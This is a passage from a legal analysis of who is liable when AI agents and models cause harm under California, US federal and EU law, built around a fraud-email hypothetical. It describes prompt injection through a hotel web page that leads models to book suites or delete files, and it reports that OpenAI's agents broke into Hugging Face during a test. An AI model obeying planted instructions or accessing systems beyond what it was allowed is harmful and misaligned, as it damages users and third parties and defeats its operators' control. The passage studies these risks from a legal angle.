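People in California generally have no duty to protect others from a stranger's crime. The California Supreme Court confirmed this in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). The main exceptions are for defendants who have a special relationship with the victim or the criminal, and for those whose own conduct created the danger.

When conduct is careless because it creates a risk of crime, the crime does not break the chain of causation, and the careless person can still be liable for the harm. For example, a hotel that leaves its master keys on the front desk can't avoid liability just because a thief used them.

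Ana connected an ordinary app, which poses little danger to strangers, and she had no warning of the break-in. Ben's claim would be stronger if she had known of the break-in and left the app connected, or had read the prompt and approved it. Even then, he would have to overcome the rule on financial losses.

The app's maker is in a position closer to the hotel's. Companies secure their servers because intruders may break in and misuse them. If the maker had ignored a warning, Ben could argue that ignoring it was careless because it risked this kind of break-in.

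Causation would be harder for Ben to prove. The intruder wanted a polite email of perhaps 200 words, and could have written it unaided or with another model. If Ben would have received much the same email anyway, the maker's carelessness didn't cause his loss. He would have a better case if the email had come from the company's own address, or if the intruder had used details from customers' notes to make it convincing, because the break-in would then have supplied something the intruder couldn't easily get elsewhere.

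**The provider** built the model that wrote the email, but an honest firm might have sent the same prompt. Refusing every request for an email about new bank details would hinder many real businesses and stop few criminals. Ben's claim against the provider would be stronger if it had ignored a warning about this app or had seen the same email go out through hundreds of accounts.

The provider might also rely on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that someone else supplied. The defence fits this case less well than it fits a website that carries users' posts, because the provider's own model composed the text in response to the intruder's request.

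### California's AB 316

Companies have sometimes blamed the software itself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for the bad advice it gave about a refund.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule is usually called AB 316, after *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

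California's AB 316 removes a defence but creates no new duty, so a plaintiff suing for negligence would still have to prove it. Defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, they can also present evidence that another person was at fault.

AB 316 changes little for Ben. The model did what the intruder asked, so the app's maker would blame the intruder rather than the AI, and the statute allows that. The statute clearly covers the provider, because it developed the model. Whether Ana "used" AI is debatable, since she neither wrote the prompt nor saw the answer.

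The statute matters more for the hotel suite. If the skill's model simply picked an expensive room, its developer could not argue that the model had made its own choice. Prompt injection is less clear. The developer may blame whoever hid an instruction on a hotel's web page, but the developer's own model obeyed that instruction, and the developer can't present that as something the AI did by itself.

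A defendant may not save much by blaming someone else. Suppose a jury assigned 70% of the fault to the intruder, 20% to the app's maker and 10% to Ben for not phoning his builder. California would reduce Ben's $4,000 by his share of the fault, to $3,600. The state holds each wrongdoer liable for the whole award for financial losses, so Ben could collect all $3,600 from the maker. The maker would then have to find the intruder to recover the intruder's share.

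### Amazon v. Perplexity

Ana gave the note-taking app access, which OpenAI permits and Anthropic does not. The closest American case, which involves shopping, concerns whether a user's permission is enough when the service itself has refused.

Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. The Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

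Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the store. The Assistant did not send the line of text that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that this interfered with its management of security risks, and cited reports that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection.

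Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information, causing at least $5,000 of loss in a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon while the case continued. She found that a customer's permission did not amount to Amazon's authorisation, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), supports that view. Users had willingly shared their Facebook logins with another company. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states,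 held that Facebook could still revoke that company's access. The company broke the law when it kept accessing Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter.

The Ninth Circuit suspended Chesney's order during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August. Judge Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) concerns who had entered Amazon's computers.

Perplexity argued that it had never accessed Amazon's computers. It said that Amazon's pages went to the customer's computer, and that screenshots went to Perplexity only afterward. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address without Apple itself accessing the online store. It also said that any intention behind the purchase was the customer's.

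Amazon replied that Safari passively displays pages, while the Assistant decides where to click. Perplexity had described the Assistant as acting like an efficient human shopper. Amazon argued that the clicks were attributable to Perplexity because its servers directed them.

The three judges sided with Perplexity. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer entered Amazon's computers with the tool's help. Because the act is mainly a criminal statute, the judges also resolved any ambiguity against liability. They worried that under Amazon's reading, customers who asked the Assistant to shop might be guilty of helping with a crime.

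Amazon asked the court to rehear the case. According to MLex (2026), it argued that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents, and that the panel had failed to follow *Power Ventures*. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest request, presumably this one (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case can now continue before Chesney. As of early December, no final judgment was known.

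### What the ruling leaves undecided

The appeals court found that Perplexity probably had not entered Amazon's computers, so it did not have to decide whether a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. *Power Ventures* is still good law for a company that does enter another company's computers.

It was also a preliminary ruling on limited evidence. Smith left open whether Perplexity might be liable if it controlled the Assistant more closely, and whether it might be liable under other laws, including tort law. According to a footnote, Amazon may still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

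The EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, called the outcome right both legally and technically. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026) also welcomed it as better precedent than the order it replaced, but warned that Perplexity might still face legal trouble. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, commented on McCarthy's post that a software company may become the legally responsible party once it does enough to help its users, and that nobody knows how much help is enough.

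Goldman also asked where the ruling leaves users. If the customer is the one who accesses the site, the customer may be breaking Amazon's terms. The judges wanted to protect customers from criminal liability, and their reasoning does that for people who are already allowed to use the site, but it doesn't protect them from having their accounts closed.

### From a shop to a model account

If a user connects an outside coding tool to a Claude plan although Anthropic forbids it, whether the tool's maker is liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) may depend on which machine sends the requests. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that agents that do not go through the user's computer carry more legal risk.

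| How the requests reach the provider | Who probably enters the provider's computers | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A program on Ana's laptop sends them | Ana, using a tool | *Amazon v. Perplexity* |
| The maker's own server sends them with Ana's token | The maker, perhaps together with Ana | *Power Ventures*, especially after the provider has told the maker to stop |
| A thief's server sends them with a stolen key | The thief | Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen keys, where no customer had given permission |

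The reasoning applies best to the first row. The same tool on the same plan would be legally safer for its maker if the maker moved one piece of software from its own server to Ana's laptop. This difference, which could seem odd, follows from a statute about breaking into computers that was never meant to settle who may use a subscription.

A model provider also has a better commercial reason than Amazon to object. Amazon makes a sale when an agent buys something, but a provider earns nothing extra when a customer uses an outside tool on a fixed-price plan. This gives a court a reason to take the provider's contract seriously, but it doesn't make a breach of that contract hacking. Anthropic can enforce its rule without the CFAA by blocking the tool or closing Ana's account.

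None of this would get Ben his money back. The CFAA allows private lawsuits, but nobody broke into Ben's computer, and his $4,000 loss is also below the statute's threshold.

### Why a stolen key is not like a stolen credit card

If a thief uses Ana's credit card, the federal Truth in Lending Act limits what she can owe the card company to $50, and she owes nothing for purchases made after she reports the theft. If she disputes a charge, the company has to prove that the use was authorised or that it met the conditions for holding her liable. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act gives debit card users weaker protection. Their limit is $50 if they report the loss within two business days of learning of it, but it can rise to $500 if they report later, and they can lose more if they ignore a bank statement for more than 60 days.

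No federal statute or regulation appears to set a similar limit for AI accounts. The credit card rules cover cards and similar devices for buying on credit, and the debit rules cover accounts that hold consumers' money, such as bank accounts. An API key gives access to one company's service, and a monthly quota is not money. Congress set the credit card limit in 1970, after banks had mailed cards to people who hadn't requested them. Stolen model use is a much newer problem. Private subscribers often lose only part of a usage allowance, which may be why there has been little pressure for a law.

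Paying by card doesn't solve this problem. If a thief's prompts trigger an automatic purchase of credits, the provider charges Ana's card under a permission she gave it. The card company could reasonably treat that as an authorised charge, even though a stranger used the credits. Ana would then depend on the provider's willingness to return the credits.

A similar law for model accounts would help the owner of a stolen key more than Ana. The $50 card limit covers only use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and an Alabama appeals court held that the limit did not apply because the man had handed over the card voluntarily. Ana also gave the app access to her plan voluntarily. She could argue that she never gave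 the intruder access, but the provider would reply that the request came through the app she had approved.

Congress could adapt the rule by ending the account holder's liability once they report the problem, and by treating an intruder's use as unauthorised even when it comes through an approved app. Businesses might need different terms. The card law lets an issuer agree on greater liability with an organisation that has cards for ten or more employees.

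Any such limit would apply to what Ana owes her provider, not to Ben's loss. The card laws don't cover Ben's loss either, because he sent the payment himself.

### Dividing duties by who can prevent the harm

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose a way to settle disputes like Amazon's. A user could authorise an agent to do what the user may already do by hand, within set limits, and could withdraw permission at any time. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it was automated. To be certified, an agent would have to keep reliable logs, collect no more data than it needs and respect limits on how often it makes requests, among other things.

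Zhang and Xu argue on economic grounds that developers will hesitate to build agents for a platform that can ban any agent at will, but may neglect risks to other people if the platform can't ban any. In their hypothetical shopping example, developers invested 47% of the ideal amount when the platform could ban agents at will, and 94% under certification. They chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so the figures aren't estimates for Amazon or anyone else.

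Comet might not have qualified for certification, because certified agents would have to disclose that they are automated where this matters to the platform's integrity. Central to Amazon's complaint was that the Assistant did not disclose this.

The proposal also divides liability, on the principle that each risk should fall on whoever can best prevent, monitor or control it.

| Party | Main responsibilities | In Ana's case |
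|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Acting outside the user's permission, unsafe automation under its control, missing logs | The app's maker, whose server asked for a letter that had nothing to do with notes |
| Host platform | Arbitrary refusals, careless login or interface security | Ana's AI provider, which is probably not at fault if its sign-in worked |
| Account holder | Knowingly authorising a malicious agent, giving fraudulent instructions, knowingly overriding required warnings | Ana, who did none of these |
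| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt review | Whoever approved the app, if it passed over an obvious hole |

This division suits Ana because it puts the burden on the company that could have secured the server and holds her responsible only for what she could know. Certified companies would need procedures for stolen credentials and unauthorised actions, so a certified maker could hardly disclaim responsibility for a break-in by arguing that an intruder had taken control of the server.

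It helps Ben less. Zhang and Xu say that third parties deserve protection, but do not say when someone in Ben's position could sue. They suggest that providers of high-risk agents might have to carry insurance or post a bond, which would provide money to compensate an injured person. For low-risk work such as basic summarising, they recommend lighter checks. The provider of a note-taking app might therefore never have had to buy insurance, although an intruder could use the app to write fraudulent email as easily as any other.

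### Holding the recipient responsible

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, starts from promise theory, which studies systems whose parts make their own decisions. In this theory, each part can make promises only about its own behaviour. Someone who receives an offer or an output is free to refuse it, so whoever accepts it and acts on it is responsible for that choice. Burgess calls this the Downstream Principle.

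In an AI agent, the model accepts a prompt and the program around it acts on the reply. The agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent, and the end user has final responsibility for using the whole chain.

The principle works well for the hotel suite. The skill could have rejected an expensive room, and the travel company could have checked the skill's choice against Ana's limit, so each accepted something it should have refused. A company that runs an agent could not excuse itself by saying the model recommended the action.

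It also identifies the intruder, who took the model's text and chose to send it. Ana's responsibility, however, depends on how the app was connected. If its server called the provider directly, she never received the text and so accepted nothing. With sampling, the AI program on her laptop received the text and passed it to the server without asking her, so she might have to answer for what the program did, even though she knew as little as in the first case.

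Ben, the last person downstream, was free to ignore the email but paid. Taken literally, the principle makes him responsible for his own loss, although the email's whole purpose was to deceive him. A court would consider what he had reason to suspect, and would probably reduce his damages only if he had been careless.

Burgess allows for some of this, since negligence may shift the blame, and where many parts contributed, the result may have to be a compromise based on what each party intended. Those exceptions decide most of Ben's case. An investigator can use the principle to find where somebody could have refused, but a person who had no reason to refuse has done nothing wrong by accepting.

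## Liability in European Union law

In the European Union, too, Ben would probably have to prove that someone was careless, and national law would decide what that person owed him. The EU's AI Act gives him no right to damages. A revised directive on product liability makes software companies liable for certain harms even if they took care, but it doesn't cover money lost to fraud. Ana would have a much better claim under the directive if the intruder had used the app to destroy her family photographs.

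Suppose that Ana, Ben and the app's maker are all in the EU, and that Ben lost €4,000.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies in every member state without a national law. It gives most of its duties to "providers" and some to "deployers". A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. Both OpenAI and a small company that sells an AI app built on OpenAI's model are providers. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity, so Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) is too broad when it describes deployers simply as users.

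The act has no separate role for a requesting party, so a court would have to fit each person into the roles the act defines.

- **An app uses Ana's plan.** OpenAI is the provider of the model, and the app's maker is probably the provider of the app. Ana has no role while she keeps private notes. If she used the app for her work as a translator she would be a deployer, although the intruder's prompt would be no more hers than before.
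- **A server uses a company's model through sampling.** The company is the deployer, because its own client picks the model and can refuse the request. The server's operator wrote the prompt but may have no role, unless it supplies an AI system of its own.
- **A thief uses a stolen key.** If "authority" means control, the thief is the deployer, since running a fraud for profit is hardly a personal activity. If it means a right to use the system, there is no deployer at all. Reading it as control makes more sense, because the duties then fall on the person who acts, though a thief is unlikely to perform them.

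### Duties for high-risk systems

These labels matter mainly for high-risk systems, the only ones to which the act's main duties apply. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of high-risk uses, but not writing emails or summarising notes.

Article 25 covers supply chains. A company that takes a general assistant and sells it as a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original provider must cooperate and supply the necessary technical information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. Firms that supply tools or components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its provider on what information and technical access they will give. Such an agreement would be hard to arrange when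 a user decides on the spot to connect a server.

Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, watch for problems and report serious incidents. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Ben learned of the fraud after six weeks, when the evidence was no longer in the 30-day log. A six-month rule would have preserved it, but no such rule covers a note-taking app.

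None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, stand-alone systems have until 2 December 2027, and systems that serve as safety components in regulated products have until 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the amendment mainly changes deadlines and keeps the risk-based approach.

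Companies that make general-purpose models must document them, and those with the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 December 2026, AI-generated content has had to carry a machine-readable label. A label on the email might have shown Ben's bank that a model wrote it, but not whose account the model ran on, and the intruder could have removed the label by retyping the text.

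Authorities enforce the act, mostly through fines. Ben could complain to an authority, but it could not order anyone to repay him. A breach of the act might still help him in a national court as evidence of carelessness.

### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets injured people bring their own claims. It imposes liability without fault, so they must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

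Software counts as a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information does not count as a product, so a bad recipe from a model is not a defective product, although the software that produced it might be. This distinction would also be a problem for Ben, since an email harmed him only because he believed what it said.

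The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes an MCP server is therefore not liable under it, but a company that builds the volunteer's code into a paid app is liable for defects in that code.

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property, or the loss of private data. The European Parliament and Council expressly excluded "pure economic loss", which is financial loss that does not result from one of those harms.

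| What happens | Does the directive cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ben pays €4,000 to a fraudster | No | The loss is purely financial |
| A chain of agents books Ana a €900 suite | No | The loss is purely financial |
| An intruder uses up Ana's quota | No | The loss is purely financial |
| Ben becomes clinically depressed after the fraud | Possibly, for treatment and lost income, but not for the €4,000 | Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm |
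| An intruder deletes Ana's private photographs, and she has no backup | Yes, if a defect caused it | The directive protects private data |
| An intruder deletes notes that Ana also uses for work | No | Any professional use of the data rules out the claim |
| An intruder copies her photographs but leaves the originals | No | A leak is a matter for data protection law |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the same rule to companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. The rule makes them pay for harm to people without proof of fault, but it doesn't cover lost money. *Agents IA* cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive therefore offers the least help with financial loss, the harm that an agent that shops or invests is most likely to cause.

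### If the intruder destroys Ana's files

In a variation on the example, the app's maker launches a new version in 2027 that can organise files on Ana's laptop, still using the model on her plan. An intruder gets into the maker's server through a vulnerability that a security update would have fixed, and has the model delete a folder of family photographs. Ana has no backup, and a data recovery firm charges her €600 to restore them.

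Ana has suffered a kind of damage the law covers, so she must next show that the app was defective. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. A court would consider the app's expected uses, what people might connect it to, and any cybersecurity rules that bear on safety. The break-in alone would not prove a defect, because a determined attacker can sometimes defeat good security. The missing update is much stronger evidence. Manufacturers can usually avoid liability for a defect that arose after release, but not if it arose because they failed to supply a security update that was within their control.

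Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability where a defect also caused the damage. The European Parliament and Council give the exploitation of a security hole as an example. Ana could therefore recover the whole €600 from the maker, even though the intruder also contributed to the damage. The maker could not rely on a liability cap in its terms either, since Article 15 forbids contracts to limit this kind of claim.

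A court could reduce or refuse her compensation if she had carelessly failed to install the update after the maker released it. The same might happen if she had turned off an approval screen that would have shown her the deletion, provided the risk was clear to her.

Whether the product was defective is a harder question in a case of prompt injection, where nobody broke into the server and the model deleted the photographs because it followed instructions on a web page. The maker might say that no company can yet stop models from following such instructions. It could hardly call the weakness undiscoverable, which is a separate defence in most member states, because researchers have written about it for years. Ana would do better to argue that the app's design was defective, because people can reasonably expect an app to ask before it deletes anything if its maker knows that the model may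 follow strangers' instructions.

### Whether the model's provider shares the liability

Ana might also have a claim against OpenAI, since a manufacturer is liable for defective components that others connect to its product with its consent. OpenAI decides which apps may use a customer's plan, so she could argue that it consented to this one. The recitals, introductory notes that courts use to interpret the articles, weaken her argument somewhat. Under them, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible or by recommending certain brands. Approving an individual app seems to go further, but no court has decided whether it counts as consent.

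The developer of a program that accepts any MCP server is in a safer position, having only made the connection possible. But the program is also a product, and Ana could argue that it was defective if it ran the server's request without asking her. The protocol recommends that a person be able to refuse such requests, which would support her argument, although this is not a legal requirement.

Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can collect the full amount from any of them. If the maker is outside the EU, she may be able to claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If she cannot claim against any of these, she can ask a distributor to name a responsible company in the EU. The distributor becomes liable if it does not name either such a company or its own supplier within a month.

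### Evidence and presumptions

Ana can't see what happened on the maker's server. If she presents enough to make her claim plausible, Article 9 requires a court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, but only as much as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the maker to present the evidence in a form she can understand, which may mean compiling a new document from the logs.

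This covers only evidence that the defendant has. If Ana sues the maker alone, the directive does not entitle her to logs held by OpenAI, though national procedure might. She also cannot obtain logs that the maker has already deleted.

The court must presume that the app was defective if the maker fails to disclose the evidence, if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, Ana need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely, and she would not have to explain the model's inner workings. The maker can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

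### When the new rules apply

The directive covers products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text covered products placed on the market after 9 December, which would have left products launched on that day under neither the old directive nor the new one. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

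Many apps and models were on the market before then, and the 1985 directive still governs those. An update brings a product under the new rules only if it is a substantial modification. A bug fix would not qualify, but an update that lets a note-taking app delete files probably would if the maker had not foreseen the change when it first assessed the app's risks, because the update changes what the app is for and creates a new danger. Courts can expect many arguments about which updates are substantial when software changes every week.

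Member states must also pass national laws to put the directive into effect, a step known as transposition, by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written in late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve more states had drafts. It found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany has since passed its law, which Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) describes as the country's first full revision of these rules since 1989. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that, as of 4 December, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament.

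If Ana lives in a state that is late in implementing the directive, she generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. Her court must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows, and she may have a claim against the state for the delay. The rules may also differ slightly between states that meet the deadline. Reed Smith notes that Finland continues to exclude the defence for undiscoverable defects, and that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording for when proof becomes too difficult.

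### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue someone whose carelessness led an AI system to cause harm, including financial harm where national law already allowed compensation for it. The directive would have left the basic rules of fault to the member states and added two measures to help claimants prove their case.

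One measure would have let a court order a provider or a professional user to hand over evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing damage, in some cases before the injured person had sued anyone. The other would have helped the injured person prove causation. If Ben had proved that the app's maker breached a duty meant to prevent this sort of loss, and that the breach had probably influenced the model's output, the court could have presumed that it did. For a system that was not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove. It would seldom have applied to a private user like Ana, unless she had materially interfered with how the system ran or had failed to control it when she was required and able to.

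Ben might still not have recovered his money under the proposal. The app is not high-risk, so he would have had no special right to its logs. He would still have had to prove that the maker was careless and that the email led him to pay. The proposal was also not meant for cases where an AI system only supplied information and a person decided what to do with it. A court might have seen the intruder's decision to send the email as such a case.

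The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules in a parliamentary debate in October 2026, and that the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the AI Act does not compensate injured people. A better argument against a new law is that national courts can already hear claims for carelessness and might develop the rules sensibly as cases arrive.

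Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a new act that also covers testing and development. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, a case that current rules do not cover. Hugging Face could not use the product liability directive because it is a company, and a model still in testing may not be on the market.

### What national fault law has to decide

Ben can rely only on national law, which the product liability directive expressly preserves. He would face much the same questions as in California, including whether he can recover a purely financial loss.

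Member states differ widely on liability for financial loss. French law has a broad principle that anyone whose fault causes damage must compensate for it, and it does not treat financial loss as a special category. German law generally requires compensation when carelessness injures a person or damages property. To recover lost money alone there, Ben would usually need to show that the maker broke a law designed to protect people like him, or deliberately harmed him in a way that offends good morals. The intruder clearly harmed him in that way, but a maker with a careless security team did not. The maker could therefore have to pay €4,000 in France and nothing in Germany for the same email.

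When more than one country's law could govern a claim, EU rules generally require courts to apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. For a bank transfer, the parties may disagree about which country that is.

### Open Wi-Fi as a precedent for lending an account

The closest EU precedent for Ana's own liability is the case of Tobias Mc Fadden, who ran a shop in Germany that sold lighting and sound systems and offered free Wi-Fi without a password to attract customers. In 2010 someone used the Wi-Fi to share a piece of music illegally. Sony Music, which held the rights, wanted damages, an order against further infringements, and its costs.

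The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-484/14* (2016) held that Mc Fadden did not have to pay damages for what the user had done. EU law protects a service that carries other people's data, as long as it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient or alter the content. This "mere conduit" protection is now part of the Digital Services Act. A national court could still order him to password-protect the network. The European Audiovisual Observatory adds that users would have to reveal their identity to get the password, and that a court could not make him monitor all the traffic, or cut off the connection completely without considering milder measures.

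The judgment treats paying for a stranger's past act differently from taking precautions against future ones. Applied to Ana's case, it suggests she should not owe Ben €4,000, but that a court could reasonably order her to disconnect the app. A shop with a public chatbot might have to make customers log in so that it could tell them apart.

The comparison with Wi-Fi is limited because a network passes on what its users send and, as the Kluwer Copyright Blog points out, does not normally store it for long. A model writes new text, so the company that runs it would struggle to claim that it is a mere conduit. With sampling, the program on Ana's laptop relays a prompt and a reply, but it also selects the model and requests the text.

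The protection also covers only commercial services. Mc Fadden's free Wi-Fi qualified because he used it to advertise his shop, but Ana was not offering a service to anyone. She would probably have to rely on ordinary fault law, which gives her a good defence because she was not careless. On the facts, her case is more sympathetic than his, since she let in one app while he opened his network to every passer-by.

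Mc Fadden's case also concerned an outsider's claim for damages. The ruling doesn't stop Ana's provider from holding her to the contract she accepted, or from closing her account even if a milder measure would have been enough.
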